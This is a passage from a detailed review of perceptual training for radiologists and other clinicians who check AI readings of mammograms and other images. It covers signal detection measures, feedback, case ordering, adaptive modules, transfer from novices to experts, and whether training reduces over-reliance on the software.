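The odds are the number of diseased cases per healthy case. In the students' experiment, they were 7 to 3 in one practice set and 3 to 7 in the other. An ideal reader with a d′ of 1.9 who expected the practice mix to continue would differ by about 0.9 between the two sets. The students differed by a little over half that much, although nobody had told them the proportions.

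Going from a training set with 50% cancers to a population with 0.4% is a much bigger change, and it raises the best threshold by about 2.8 standard deviations for a reader with a d′ of 2. Real readers won't follow the formula exactly, but training on too many diseased cases will tend to make them too ready to call images abnormal. Johnston, Ji and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and inflamed appendixes in *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images* (2020), and acknowledged that they may have trained an incorrect bias.

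The fault raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. In people who review AI readings, it could easily be mistaken for success, because a reviewer who recalls more women will also catch more of the cancers the software missed. One possible remedy, which none of these experiments tried, is to train perception on a balanced set of cases and then reset the threshold with a long block of mostly normal ones.

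### Feedback that shows where to look

Johnston and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on feedback. Their trainees looked at a single slice from an abdominal CT scan and decided whether it showed appendicitis. In the main experiment, the program then told them whether they were right and displayed an arrow pointing at the appendix. The 49 students whose data the researchers analysed reached a d′ of 0.97 on the training images and 1.18 on new ones. (Radiologists scored about 2.9 on the same task.)

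Another 14 students did the same training without the arrow. They reached only 0.33 on the training images, and their score on new images was not reliably better than guessing. The difference between the groups is large, but they were in separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to see the arrow. Students can't learn much from being told they misjudged the appendix if they don't know where it is.

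Adding arrows, circles and short descriptions to the liver images did not improve training. Marris and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of a single training session with 90 livers. Two versions included these annotations, which covered three features that the radiologists considered important, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels, but all four groups improved by similar amounts. In this task the evidence was spread over several parts of four ultrasound views and mostly varied by degree, so pointing at a feature did not show trainees how to grade it.

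Location feedback should therefore do more to prevent search errors than decision errors. To make fewer decision errors, trainees may need to see many similar lesions next to harmless lookalikes.

Side-by-side images are one way to provide that comparison, but the results are mixed. Marris and colleagues trained 71 people by showing them two livers, naming both grades and asking which liver had which. Their average error on the seven-point scale fell by about 0.33 of a grade, compared with 0.69 among 90 people who graded one liver at a time. The side-by-side group never practised grading, which the test required, and saw half as many views of each liver.

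Jacoby and Kellman used pairs more successfully. Their trainees saw two skin lesions and had to click on the one named, such as the wart. After 500 such trials, their accuracy at naming new lesions had risen from 17% to 73%, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the study had no comparison group, each test had only 20 images, and the researchers excluded three people for improving too little, which inflates the average slightly. They chose pairs partly because of earlier work on skin lesions, including Jacoby, Massey and Kellman's *Comparison Training Improves Perceptual Learning of Skin Cancer Diagnoses* (2024).

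Pairs have another drawback for screening. If one of two images always contains cancer, the trainee only has to pick the more suspicious one and never has to decide how much suspicion justifies a recall. Designers who use pairs should probably add practice with single images.

### A block of trials, step by step

Suppose a breast unit wants its reviewers to get better at recognising architectural distortion, where tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without a clear mass. The training designer has 60 mammograms showing biopsy-proven cancers of this kind and 60 normal mammograms from patients whose follow-up examination was also normal. She sets aside 20 of each for testing. The first training block uses 40 of the remaining 80, 20 with cancer and 20 normal, in random order.

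The first mammogram appears without AI marks. The trainee takes as long as he likes, chooses "recall" and clicks on the spot that worries him. The program confirms the cancer and outlines it with a margin of surrounding tissue. He can switch the outline off and look again.

The second mammogram is normal, but he recalls the woman because of overlapping tissue. The program shows him that her next examination was clear and leaves his mark on the screen so that he can study what misled him. On the third he correctly chooses "recall" but clicks on the wrong breast. A program that recorded only yes or no would count this as a success. On the fourth he chooses "routine screening", and the program outlines the cancer he missed.

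By the end of the block he has recalled 14 of the 20 women with cancer and 6 of the 20 without, which gives a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. The next day, on the other 40 mammograms, he recalls 17 with cancer and 9 without. His sensitivity has risen from 70% to 85%, but his d′ has risen only to 1.16 and his c has fallen to −0.46. He has mostly become more willing to recall women. If the program had reported only the cancers he found, both he and the designer would have thought he was learning quickly.

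### Easy cases first

Starting with easy cases seems natural, but the designer needs a measure of difficulty to do so. Sha and colleagues had a database with a subtlety rating for each tumour. *Pilot Evaluation of an Online Resource for Learning Paediatric Chest Radiograph Interpretation* averaged the judgements of 12 trainees and students on features such as how typical and how subtle each image was. Johnston and colleagues used the error rates of earlier trainees.

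They then gave 12 students the easier half of the images for two sessions, a mixture in the third, and the harder half in the last two. These students did no better than those who had seen the images in random order. Their d′ on new images was 0.95, compared with 1.18 for the random-order group, and their d′ on the hard training images was 0.41, compared with 0.57. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 12 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

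Johnston and colleagues also report that the easy-to-hard group learned more slowly. This is doubtful because they define their learning rate so that smaller numbers mean faster learning, and the easy-to-hard group had the smaller numbers.

*The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* seems to contradict them, because it found a benefit from starting with easy images of melanomas and harmless lesions. But its comparison group started with the hardest images, while the one in the appendicitis study saw images in random order. Both results would make sense if starting with hard cases harms learning and a random order works about as well as starting with easy cases.

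Marris and colleagues tried simplifying the task. Some trainees first used only the brightness of the liver to separate normal livers from the rest, then added a second feature and a few more grades, and finally used all three features and the full scale. This did not help either, perhaps because the features are informative only in combination.

Instruction should probably come before practice. In the experiment by van Geel and colleagues, students who watched the lecture first had a specificity about six percentage points higher than those who practised first, and nearly the same sensitivity. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) suggests teaching the normal appearance before any abnormalities, because some of the skills novices acquired were related to how well they had learned what normal images look like. That relationship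 is only a correlation, and the study did not compare teaching orders.

### Software that chooses the next case

An adaptive module adjusts the order of cases to each trainee. Typically, a category of case that the trainee gets wrong comes back after a few trials, one they get right slowly comes back later, and one they get right quickly comes back later still. Once the trainee has answered a category correctly and quickly several times, the module drops it and spends the time on the others. Speed matters because a slow correct answer may come from working through a rule, while a fast one suggests that the trainee recognises the pattern. Mettler and Kellman (2014) describe earlier uses of perceptual learning modules in aviation and mathematics.

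Some evidence suggests that adaptive modules work in medicine, but there is less evidence that they work because they are adaptive. *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* (2025) summarises work by Krasne and colleagues in which students improved after using an adaptive web module on tissue slides and retained the skill a year later. In *Does self-modulated learning vs. algorithm-regulated learning of dermatology morphology affect learning efficiency*, Traboulsi, Hardin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned medical students to decide when to retire a case or to have an algorithm decide. The algorithm led students to complete more cases, but this does not show that they learned more from each one.

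Most adaptive modules judge progress by accuracy alone. Kellman, Krasne and colleagues point out in *Connecting Adaptive Perceptual Learning and Signal Detection Theory in Skin Cancer Screening* that this ignores response bias. A trainee who answers "melanoma" whenever in doubt will get nearly every melanoma right, so the module may treat the category as learned and stop showing it, even though the trainee can't distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole. Kellman and colleagues changed the sequencing to also account for false alarms. Modules for clinicians who review AI readings need the same correction.

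### How much practice

The designer also has to decide whether trainees should see a few images many times or many images a few times. Sha and colleagues compared the two. In each trial, the trainee saw a healthy and a cancerous chest X-ray side by side, chose the cancerous one and then clicked on the tumour, with feedback after each step. Everyone did 180 trials a day for four days, but 36 people saw 30 pairs 24 times each, while 24 people saw 60 pairs 12 times each.

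On the images they had practised with, the group with fewer images reached a d′ of about 1.3 and the group with more images about 0.8. Both groups scored about 0.8 on new images, so the extra repetition had helped mainly with the practised images. The equal scores on new images are encouraging for hospitals with few confirmed cases, and Chen and colleagues also found no harm in repeating images. But Sha and colleagues compared only two set sizes, so their result is weak evidence about a set of ten images or one of 1,000.

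Progress tends to be fastest at the start. The trainees who graded single livers did 400 trials over four sessions. By the end of the first session their average error was 1.36 grades, and in the next three it was 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07. *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (2022) describes a similar plateau, with small gains continuing until the last module.

A fixed number of trials suits some trainees much better than others. In the main appendicitis experiment, students did 800 trials in about two hours spread over five days. Their average d′ was 0.97, but the standard deviation was about 0.9, so some probably finished little better than they started. The alternative is to train to a mastery level, where people continue until they reach a set standard. *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation* set target accuracies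 for reading heart tracings in advance and recorded how much practice students needed to reach them. For reviewers of AI readings, the standard should cover false alarms as well as hits, and trainees should meet it on images they have not seen before.

### Testing what people have learned

People can memorise X-rays without intending to. Sha and colleagues cut the tumour out of each cancerous image, and a matching square out of each healthy one, and asked trainees to classify what was left. Trainees scored well above chance on images they had practised with, but not on new ones. They had apparently learned to recognise particular images as cancerous, perhaps from a detail such as a slightly dark rib cage.

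The researchers also tested the cut-out squares alone. Squares as wide as the tumour helped only a little. With squares twice as wide, 12 trainees improved on both practised and new images, which suggests that they had learned to see the contrast between a tumour and the tissue around it. The researchers did not know exactly how each tumour fitted its square, so the measurement was imprecise, but the result is a reason to include some surrounding tissue when feedback outlines a lesion.

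Trainees who have memorised the practice images will do worse on new ones, so the designer has to set some images aside before training begins to test for this. Johnston and colleagues held back 40, and their trainees did as well on these as on the practised ones. Their performance also didn't drop significantly when the images were mirrored or upside down. By contrast, people who practise on simple patterns often fail to transfer what they learn, even to a different orientation.

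Some recent studies have weaker tests. *Charting Early Brain Plasticity in Radiological Training* (2025) gave radiology interns the same 100 chest X-rays before and after training. Of these, 65 showed nodules, and the researchers had left out any nodules too subtle for beginners. Any improvement could partly reflect familiarity with the images, and it is weak evidence that interns would detect the faint lesions that AI systems are likely to miss.

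A trial of peripheral vision training has a similar problem. *Peripheral vision training improves lesion detection*, by Morton, describes an experiment with 30 undergraduates that Fenghong Wang of South China University of Technology and colleagues published in July 2025. Ten students practised recognising tuberculosis while software tracked their gaze through a webcam and darkened the centre of their view. For another ten, it darkened everything except the centre, and the last ten were controls. For ten days, the two trained groups saw 60 cases a day with the correct answers.

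The students who had practised with peripheral vision improved their accuracy from 59.5% to 68% and their sensitivity from 69% to 79.5%. Their specificity did not improve significantly, and training central vision had no significant effect on any measure. The final test repeated the first, with the same 20 tuberculosis cases and 20 healthy ones. The controls also took it twice, which makes it somewhat less likely that familiarity alone explains the gains. A significant gain in one group of ten and no significant gain in another does not show that the two kinds of training differ.

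The reported rise to 82.9% in the share of positive answers that were correct also looks wrong. On a test with 20 cases of each kind, the reported accuracy and sensitivity imply about 65%. EMJ's *Peripheral Vision Training Improves Radiology Accuracy and Speed* gives the same figures, so one journalist's slip probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. The idea is plausible because radiologists rely heavily on peripheral vision, but this trial is a weak basis for buying eye-tracking equipment.

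Most of these experiments also tested people very soon after training:

| Study | Practice trials | Days or sessions | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Geel and colleagues | 20 | One session | After a five-minute break |
| Marris and colleagues, single livers | 400 | Four sessions | End of the last session |
| Jacoby and Kellman | 500 | Two sessions | End of practice in the last session |
| Wang and colleagues | 600 | Ten days | Next day |
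| Sha and colleagues | 720 | Four days | Same day |
| Johnston and colleagues, main experiment | 800 | Five days | On a sixth day |

Months may pass after the course before a reviewer encounters a cancer that the software missed, so a gain that lasts only a day is of little use. To find out whether the gain lasts, the designer has to retest the same people after a few months on another set of new images.

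Such a test also has to record what people did in the meantime. *Assessing Rapid Visual Perception in Medical Students Trained in Ultrasound* (2025) tested one class two days after its ultrasound course and another six months after. Average accuracy was 56% in the first class and 48% in the second. But in both classes, students who had used ultrasound outside the course scored at least 80%, while the others scored below 40%.

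## Whether gains seen in novices carry over to experts

Clinicians who review AI readings are qualified and often experienced, unlike most participants in these training experiments. Claims that training "transfers" to such clinicians can mean that trained novices become as accurate as experts, that the same training improves experts, or that a skill learned on one finding or type of image helps with another. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If students match radiologists after an hour of practice, the practice evidently helped the students a lot. But the radiologists in such comparisons have usually not done this training, so how much it would help them is unknown.

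### Novices who catch up with radiologists

In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen and colleagues trained 142 novices, mostly undergraduates, in six experiments. In the two experiments that began with a test, novices judged 56% of the images correctly, little better than guessing. Depending on the experiment, participants then practised on 200 to 1,280 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of practice. Even after 1,280 images, the average novice was less accurate than the five radiologists and five junior residents who read images from the same pool.

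The students who matched the radiologists were the best five in an experiment of about 25 people. Chen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the first half of the final test and measured them on the second half, so that luck in the first half wouldn't inflate the result. They argue that comparing top students with radiologists is fair because radiologists are also selected on merit. The claim that matching radiologists takes less than an hour is an estimate based on training with 1,121 images, the point where a straight line between the results for 640 and 1,280 images reaches the radiologists' average.

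The comparison also favours the novices. They had just practised on hundreds of X-rays cropped to show a single hip, while the radiologists had no practice and could not check the other hip for comparison, as they would at work. The researchers also excluded nine people who never did better than chance because they judged them not to be engaged in the task, though some may have been trying and failing to learn.

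Novices may also be able to learn something of an expert's rapid first impression of a mammogram, which psychologists call the "gist" of abnormality. Experts' first impressions are better than chance even when the image shows only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tried to teach this skill to 15 novices in nine sessions of 720 mammograms each. The novices received feedback on whether each image was normal, but not on where to look.

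The novices' average d′ on half-second views of other mammograms rose from 0.27 to 0.38, then fell back to 0.26 after seven to ten days without practice. The differences between the three tests were not statistically significant (p = 0.077; the usual cut-off is 0.05). Radiologists in similar experiments had scored about 0.9 to 1.1 on mammograms with visible lesions.

The clearest change was that the novices called many more images abnormal after training, as their threshold (c) fell from −0.04 to −0.36. Their AUC hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.59 after). In training, 60% of the images were abnormal, which may have made the novices expect disease.

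Raat and colleagues then divided the novices by whether their d′ had tended to rise or fall over the nine sessions. The nine "learners" gained 0.21 between the first test and the one after training, while the six "non-learners" showed no significant improvement. The researchers also simulated people who answered at random and found no such gain among the simulated learners. This does not rule out day-to-day differences in alertness, because the test came directly after the ninth session and someone who was unusually alert that day would have looked like a learner in both. The learners had also been better than chance at the hardest images before any training, and most of their gain had disappeared by the final test.

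*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a much higher d′ of 1.06 for 20 undergraduates who had trained on microscope images of skin for about 45 minutes. They did nearly as well on new images as on ones they had already seen. But the researchers did not test them before training, so the size of their gain is unknown, and no pathologists read the same images. All the students met the module's mastery standard of three quick, correct answers in a row for each category, but immediately afterwards they named the right category for only 42% of new images, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

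Comparing novices with experts from other experiments can be very misleading. Raat and colleagues cite a study in which novices reached a d′ of 2.5 on mammograms after about 600 practice images, and another in which radiologists scored 1.9. The novices had not become better than radiologists; their mammograms all showed either healthy tissue or an obvious abnormality.

### Training people who are already qualified

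Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, studied 37 British mammogram readers who took a one-day course in a shortened form of breast MRI. Seventeen already read full breast MRI scans at work and 20 did not. They practised on 29 scans and could reveal the answer to each. Typically three or four months later, they read 125 test scans without feedback, in a different random order for each reader.

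The newcomers' specificity kept improving during the test, from 81% on the first 55 scans to 83% on the remaining 70 (p = 0.02), while their sensitivity stayed about the same. The experienced readers' accuracy did not change significantly, but their median time per scan fell from 98 seconds to 78.

This fits the idea that experts have less to learn, but two percentage points is a small gain, and Jones and colleagues did not report a test of whether the newcomers improved more than the experienced readers. They also did not test anyone before the course, so it is unclear what either group learned from it, and they measured only what readers learned from further practice without feedback. The hip-fracture novices also kept learning during their final test, so Chen and colleagues shortened it in later experiments.

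*From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026) reviews 18 studies, found in an August 2017 search, of extra training for radiologists who read mammograms. In 17 of them, at least one measure improved for at least one activity or subgroup. This standard is easy to meet, because a study with several measures has several chances to show an improvement. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* adds that sensitivity improved in every test-set study that reported it, and specificity in three-quarters of them. Many of the studies were small or had no control group.

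One of the 18 compared new and experienced screening radiologists. Timmers and colleagues gave 55 Dutch radiologists a two-day course on BI-RADS and measured how well their use of its categories agreed with an expert panel's. They used kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new radiologists improved from 0.41 to 0.50. The experienced ones went from 0.48 to 0.46 despite having plenty of room to improve, perhaps because they had settled habits in using the categories. Radiologists who disagree with the panel about a category can still find the cancer, so these scores don't show whether the course affected detection.

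The strongest trial of teaching cases in the review is by Geller and colleagues, who randomly assigned 102 American radiologists to three groups. One group worked alone through 40 cases on a DVD, another discussed them with an expert at a one-day seminar, and the third did neither. On a test set, the DVD group's odds of recalling a woman with cancer were 28% higher than the control group's, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.24). The DVD group's recalls were also more often correct, and that difference was statistically significant. The seminar group recalled more healthy women, with no reliable gain in sensitivity.

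### National test sets

The UK and Australia have schemes that let screening readers practise on test sets throughout their careers. All UK breast screening readers must take part in PERFORMS, which usually issues 60 cases twice a year, including difficult cancers. BREAST, the Australian scheme, releases new sets of 60 cases each year. Each BREAST set includes 20 cancers (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022, *Radiologist Self-training*). Readers mark any lesions they see, and after the last case they can review their answers and see where the cancers were.

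Suleiman and colleagues followed 14 Australian radiologists who used BREAST from 2011 to 2013. Geertse's review also includes a study by Urban and colleagues of 35 American radiologists who read fewer than 300 mammograms a year. These American radiologists had five feedback sessions with difficult mammograms over 11 months, and the researchers compared the first session with the fourth. The table shows these results alongside those of the MRI readers, with rough d′ and c values calculated from the group averages.

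| Readers | Practice | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume American radiologists (Urban and colleagues) | Sessions with feedback | 76% → 84% | 81% → 76% | 1.6 → 1.7 | 0.09 → −0.14 |
| Australian radiologists (Suleiman and colleagues) | Yearly test sets with feedback | 74% → 89% | 67% → 74% | 1.1 → 1.9 | −0.10 → −0.29 |
| Newcomers to breast MRI (Jones and colleagues) | Test scans without feedback | 83% → 84% | 81% → 83% | 1.8 → 1.9 | −0.04 → −0.02 |
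| Experienced breast MRI readers (Jones and colleagues) | Test scans without feedback | 88% → 89% | 90% → 89% | 2.5 → 2.5 | 0.05 → 0.00 |

The American radiologists mostly became more willing to recall women. The Australians seem to have become much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but there was no control group. Radiologists who take a voluntary test three years in a row are probably more motivated than most. Over that time, they also gained experience at work and got used to the software.

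Scores can differ by several points because different people take the test. Among radiologists who read more than 100 mammograms a week, average sensitivity on a BREAST set was 85% for those who did it at a conference workshop and 79% for those who did it at their own clinic. Yet Lewis and colleagues found no significant difference between the two settings among 13 screening radiologists who had tried both.

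*Look how far we have come*, a review of the Australian scheme, reports that 83% of radiologists who used the test sets regularly got better at marking cancers in the right place, as did all the trainees. It also cites Qenam and colleagues, who found that improvement on the test sets correlated with improvement in clinical audits. This is some evidence that the test sets benefit patients, although conscientious radiologists might improve on both without one causing the other.

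In an abstract for *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report on an optional PERFORMS set in the UK designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Among 317 readers who completed it and took the regular tests before and after, the share of cases recalled fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of healthy women correctly returned to screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. The abstract gives no figures for cancers found, so these readers may simply have raised their threshold for recall.

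A rough calculation suggests otherwise, but a small change in its assumptions reverses the result. If each regular test had 20 cancers among its 60 cases, the readers found about 78% of them before the special set and 80% afterwards. If the later test had 21 cancers, the second figure drops to 76%. The later test may also have been easier, and the abstract gives no comparison with colleagues who skipped the special set.

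PERFORMS scores are at least somewhat related to performance in real screening. In an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology*, Yan Chen, James and colleagues (2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with their real screening results. Readers with high sensitivity at work scored better than those with low sensitivity and low specificity. *Experiences with a self-test for Dutch breast screening radiologists* describes a similar test with individual feedback, but leaves the question of whether the radiologists improved to later research.

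### From one kind of image to another

Radiologists are no better than laypeople at *Where's Waldo*. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review, concludes that many other findings likewise support the view that visual expertise in medicine is specific to its field, much like expertise in chess. One possible exception is that experts in medical images were less easily fooled by illusions in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025). But people who are hard to fool may be more likely to go into radiology.

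Hospitals are more likely to need skills to transfer between similar tasks, for example from reading mammograms to reading breast MRI. The newcomers to MRI on the British course had read mammograms for a median of six years, and the course built on that experience by comparing how the same disease looks on both kinds of image. The newcomers reached a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 82%, compared with 89% and 90% for the experienced MRI readers. Five of the 20 newcomers did about as well as the experienced group.

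Everyone who took the course had a background in mammography, so the results can't show whether that experience helped. The remaining gap between experienced MRI readers and newcomers is also hard to interpret, because the groups differed in profession too. Of the 19 experienced MRI readers who attended the training, 17 were consultant radiologists, compared with one of the 22 newcomers. Most of the others were radiographers with advanced training.

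There is even less evidence about whether practice on one kind of finding helps with another. Chen and colleagues expect practice on hip fractures to help somewhat with other bones, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, the safest assumption is that reviewers should practise on the kind of lesion they need to catch.

### Why experts may gain less

Experts who already find nearly every abnormality have little left to gain, but many qualified readers fall well short of that. In a study also included in Geertse's review, Ciatto and colleagues tested 537 Italian radiologists on 150 mammograms. To pass, they had to find more than 80% of the cancers and recall fewer than 15% of the women. Only a third passed at the first attempt, rising to 55% among those who read more than 2,000 mammograms a year.

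In Korea, Lee and colleagues ran a three-day course with 250 practice cases for 141 radiologists. The radiologists' average test score rose from 56% to 78%, close to the 80% that a group of experts had scored without the course. The course was equally effective for all age groups.

Experienced screening readers do better than this, but they also miss cancers. In an abstract for the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Yan Chen (2016) reported that 726 experienced readers detected 86% of cancers in a difficult PERFORMS set, compared with 72% for 59 new readers. Experienced readers may have more to gain on the cancers that AI systems miss. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers working unaided found only 71% of those. How many of the rest they could learn to find depends on how many left a visible trace on the mammogram.

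Percentages also make experts' gains look smaller than they are. Suppose training adds 0.5 to everyone's d′, and everyone keeps a c of 0. A novice who starts with a d′ of 0.5 goes from 60% correct to 69%. An expert who starts at 2.5 goes from 89% to 93%. Their perception has improved equally, but the expert's score has risen less than half as much, and a small study could easily miss that rise. Finding no significant improvement among experienced readers is therefore weak evidence that they learned nothing.

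Another possible reason is that experts' perception is already tuned to the cases they see every day. Raat and colleagues point out that radiologists' ability to sense an abnormality at a glance is related to how many cases they read in a year, not to their years of experience. If regular exposure maintains the skill, another hundred ordinary mammograms will add little for someone who reads 5,000 a year.

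This suggests that gains should be larger on unfamiliar cases, but the Australian results don't show that. Over the three years, sensitivity rose by 20 percentage points on both the more difficult cases (from 66% to 86%) and the less difficult ones (from 78% to 98%). This is only a partial test, though, because a difficult case is not necessarily an unfamiliar one.

Experts may also search more carefully to begin with. In the hip-fracture study, radiologists and residents spent 4.6 seconds on each test image, while novices spent 2.8 seconds on each training image. Chen and colleagues cite research by Biggs and colleagues in which professional airport screeners searched for longer than other people did. Accuracy depended mainly on search time among the amateurs, and more on consistent timing among the more experienced screeners. Novices can therefore improve just by slowing down, which experts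 have probably already done. But experts aren't always slower. The experienced MRI readers took a median of 86 seconds per scan, compared with 115 for the newcomers.

### What experts can still learn

Experts have the most to learn about unfamiliar types of scan and disease. A radiologist with 20 years of mammography may have little experience of breast MRI, and a specialist in common cancers may rarely see an unusual one. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, qualified radiologists in Vietnam became better at detecting masses with spiky or star-shaped edges after a training set with immediate feedback. Vietnam has no national breast screening programme and few breast specialists, so this result may apply more to radiologists who rarely read screening mammograms than to those who read them daily.

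Even busy screening radiologists get little prompt feedback. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* describes clinical audits as the primary source of feedback for screening services. Dutch screening radiologists must read at least 3,000 examinations a year and take part in an audit every three years. In the last series of audits Geertse analyses, screening found 5.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations and had a sensitivity of about 72%. At those rates, a radiologist with the minimum workload would see about 23 women with cancer a year and miss six. A BREAST test set has nearly as many cancers, takes about an hour and a half, and shows the answers at the end.

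Radiologists learn slowly from ordinary practice. Miglioretti and colleagues found that, among American radiologists without specialist breast training, the number of women recalled for every cancer detected fell from 33 in the first year to 24 after three years and 19 after 20 years. Radiologists who had completed a fellowship in breast imaging reached the desired standard in their first year. This suggests that concentrated training can replace some years of experience, although radiologists who choose a fellowship may differ from the rest in other ways.

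To speed up feedback at work, Mullen and colleagues had ten radiologists at an American centre review all their recalls and the outcomes every week for seven months. The radiologists' recall rate on standard digital mammograms fell from 11.1% to 9.2%. They also found 3.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that they had become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Reviewing recalls also shows radiologists many of their false alarms but none of the cancers they failed to recall, which people who review AI readings would need to see too.

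### Using a study of students

If students improve on new images after a training module, the images contain cues that people can learn to see, and the feedback is good enough to teach those cues. If students learn nothing, the module may have a fault that would also waste radiologists' time, unless the task depends on medical knowledge that students lack.

The size of the students' gain and the number of images they needed are poor predictors of how experienced staff would respond to training, because a radiologist starts from a different level and may have habits to unlearn. Neither the hip-fracture study nor the half-second studies trained any experts.

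Novice comparisons between two versions of a module are probably safer to apply to experts, but they can also mislead. A radiologist doesn't need the arrow that seemed to help students in the appendicitis experiment, and may learn more from inflamed appendixes that look almost normal.

The students' results are a reasonable basis for starting a programme for readers who are new to a type of scan. For experienced readers, they justify a trial with difficult or unfamiliar cases, including some that the local software has missed. Experienced readers' scores will probably rise less, so the trial will need more cases per reader to detect the improvement.

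## Whether training reduces over-reliance

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned some clinicians to perceptual training, then compared how often trained and untrained clinicians accepted wrong AI readings. Limited searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the web up to early December 2026 found none, though they could have missed one. The nearest randomised study, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), varied whether medical trainees had AI help while they learned to diagnose lung cancer, not whether they received perceptual training.

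The available evidence comes from studies of clinicians with different amounts of experience, students who supervised a simulated spacecraft, and courses about AI. This evidence is easy to misread because a reviewer can get better at detecting cancer and still defer to the software as much as before.

### Better perception, same deference

In an example with invented numbers, an unaided reader finds 80% of cancers and recalls 20% of healthy women, which gives her a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. When the AI reading is "normal", she finds only 50% of cancers and recalls 5% of healthy women. Her d′ is still 1.64, so she can tell the two groups apart almost as well as before. But her c has risen to 0.82, which means she needs much more evidence before she contradicts the software.

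Suppose perceptual training adds 0.5 to her d′, with and without the AI reading, and changes neither threshold. Her new hit rates follow from the formulas for d′ and c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Φ, the inverse of z, turns a point on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. Unaided, her d′ is now 2.18 and her c is 0, so she finds Φ(1.09), or 86%, of the cancers. When the AI reading is wrongly "normal", her d′ is 2.14 and her c is 0.82, so she finds Φ(0.25), or 60%, of them.

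The last row of the table shows a different kind of training, which doesn't improve the clinician's perception but halves the effect of the AI reading on her threshold.

| Training | Cancers found unaided | Cancers found when the AI reading is wrongly "normal" | Gap | Healthy women recalled when the AI reading is correctly "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 5% |
| Adds 0.5 to d′ | 86% | 60% | 26 points | 3% |
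| Halves the threshold shift | 80% | 66% | 14 points | 11% |

Perceptual training has helped this reader's patients. She now finds 60 of every 100 cancers that the software misses, up from 50. Without the software she would find 86 of them, up from 80, so the gap between her unaided and aided performance has shrunk only from 30 points to 26. The software still moves her threshold by the same amount as before.

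A hospital that counted only accepted errors could easily mistake this for greater independence, because she now accepts 40% of the false "normal" readings instead of 50%. To find 80% of the cancers that the software calls normal, she would need a d′ of about 3.3, twice her starting value. For comparison, the Australian radiologists who practised on yearly test sets gained about 0.8, in a study without a control group.

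The size of the remaining gap depends partly on how an unchanged threshold is defined. The value of c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, which moves when the curves separate. Keeping c fixed therefore changes the share of healthy women the reader recalls. If she instead went on recalling 20% of healthy women unaided and 5% with a "normal" AI reading, she would find 91% and 69% of the cancers after training. The gap would then be 22 points, still most of the original 30.

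It is much less certain that the AI reading would move a trained reader's threshold as far as an untrained reader's. Someone who has learned from feedback that she is usually right might give the software less weight, and the training would then help her more than the example suggests. Training could also help less than the example suggests if reviewers look less carefully at images the software has already cleared. They may not use their new skill on those images, and their d′ would then rise less with the AI reading than without it.

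### Whether skill weakens deference

There is some reason to expect skilled people to defer less. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real automation system, summarises earlier experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to take manual control when they were more confident in themselves than in the automation.

People don't necessarily adjust their reliance on an aid to their own ability. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid less often on problems that were harder for both them and the aid. The study concludes that they were more sensitive to the aid's rising error rate than to their own difficulty with the task. If so, training might make reviewers better at reading images without making them rely more on their own judgment.

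*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 20 radiology residents reviewed 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with a percentage presented as an AI system's estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw sensible estimates for some cases and wrong ones, typically off by about 40 percentage points, for the rest. Half of the residents were in their first three years. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

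The junior residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45% of cases with a wrong one. The senior residents did so in 91% of cases with a sensible estimate and 89% with a wrong one. When the patient had cancer, a wrong estimate cut the junior residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%, while the senior residents did slightly better with a wrong estimate (96%) than with a sensible one (88%), probably by chance.

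Greater skill alone would not produce this much resistance in the worked example. If one treats the percentages for all cases as hit rates, the wrong estimates moved the junior residents by almost 0.9 standard deviations. The same shift would have lowered the senior residents' accuracy from 91% to about 68%, but it barely changed. The senior residents also seem to have noticed when the estimates were wrong, since their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the junior residents' fell only from 4 to 3.

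However, the residents read written descriptions of the findings and saw no images, so the study can't show that better perception protected anyone. The senior residents also had more years of general training in addition to the breast rotation. Because nobody judged the cases without an AI estimate, part of the junior residents' 32-point fall may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled by wrong advice.

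The same study suggests that recognising a finding is not always enough. In 19% of the cases that residents put in the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still recommended the management that matched the estimate.

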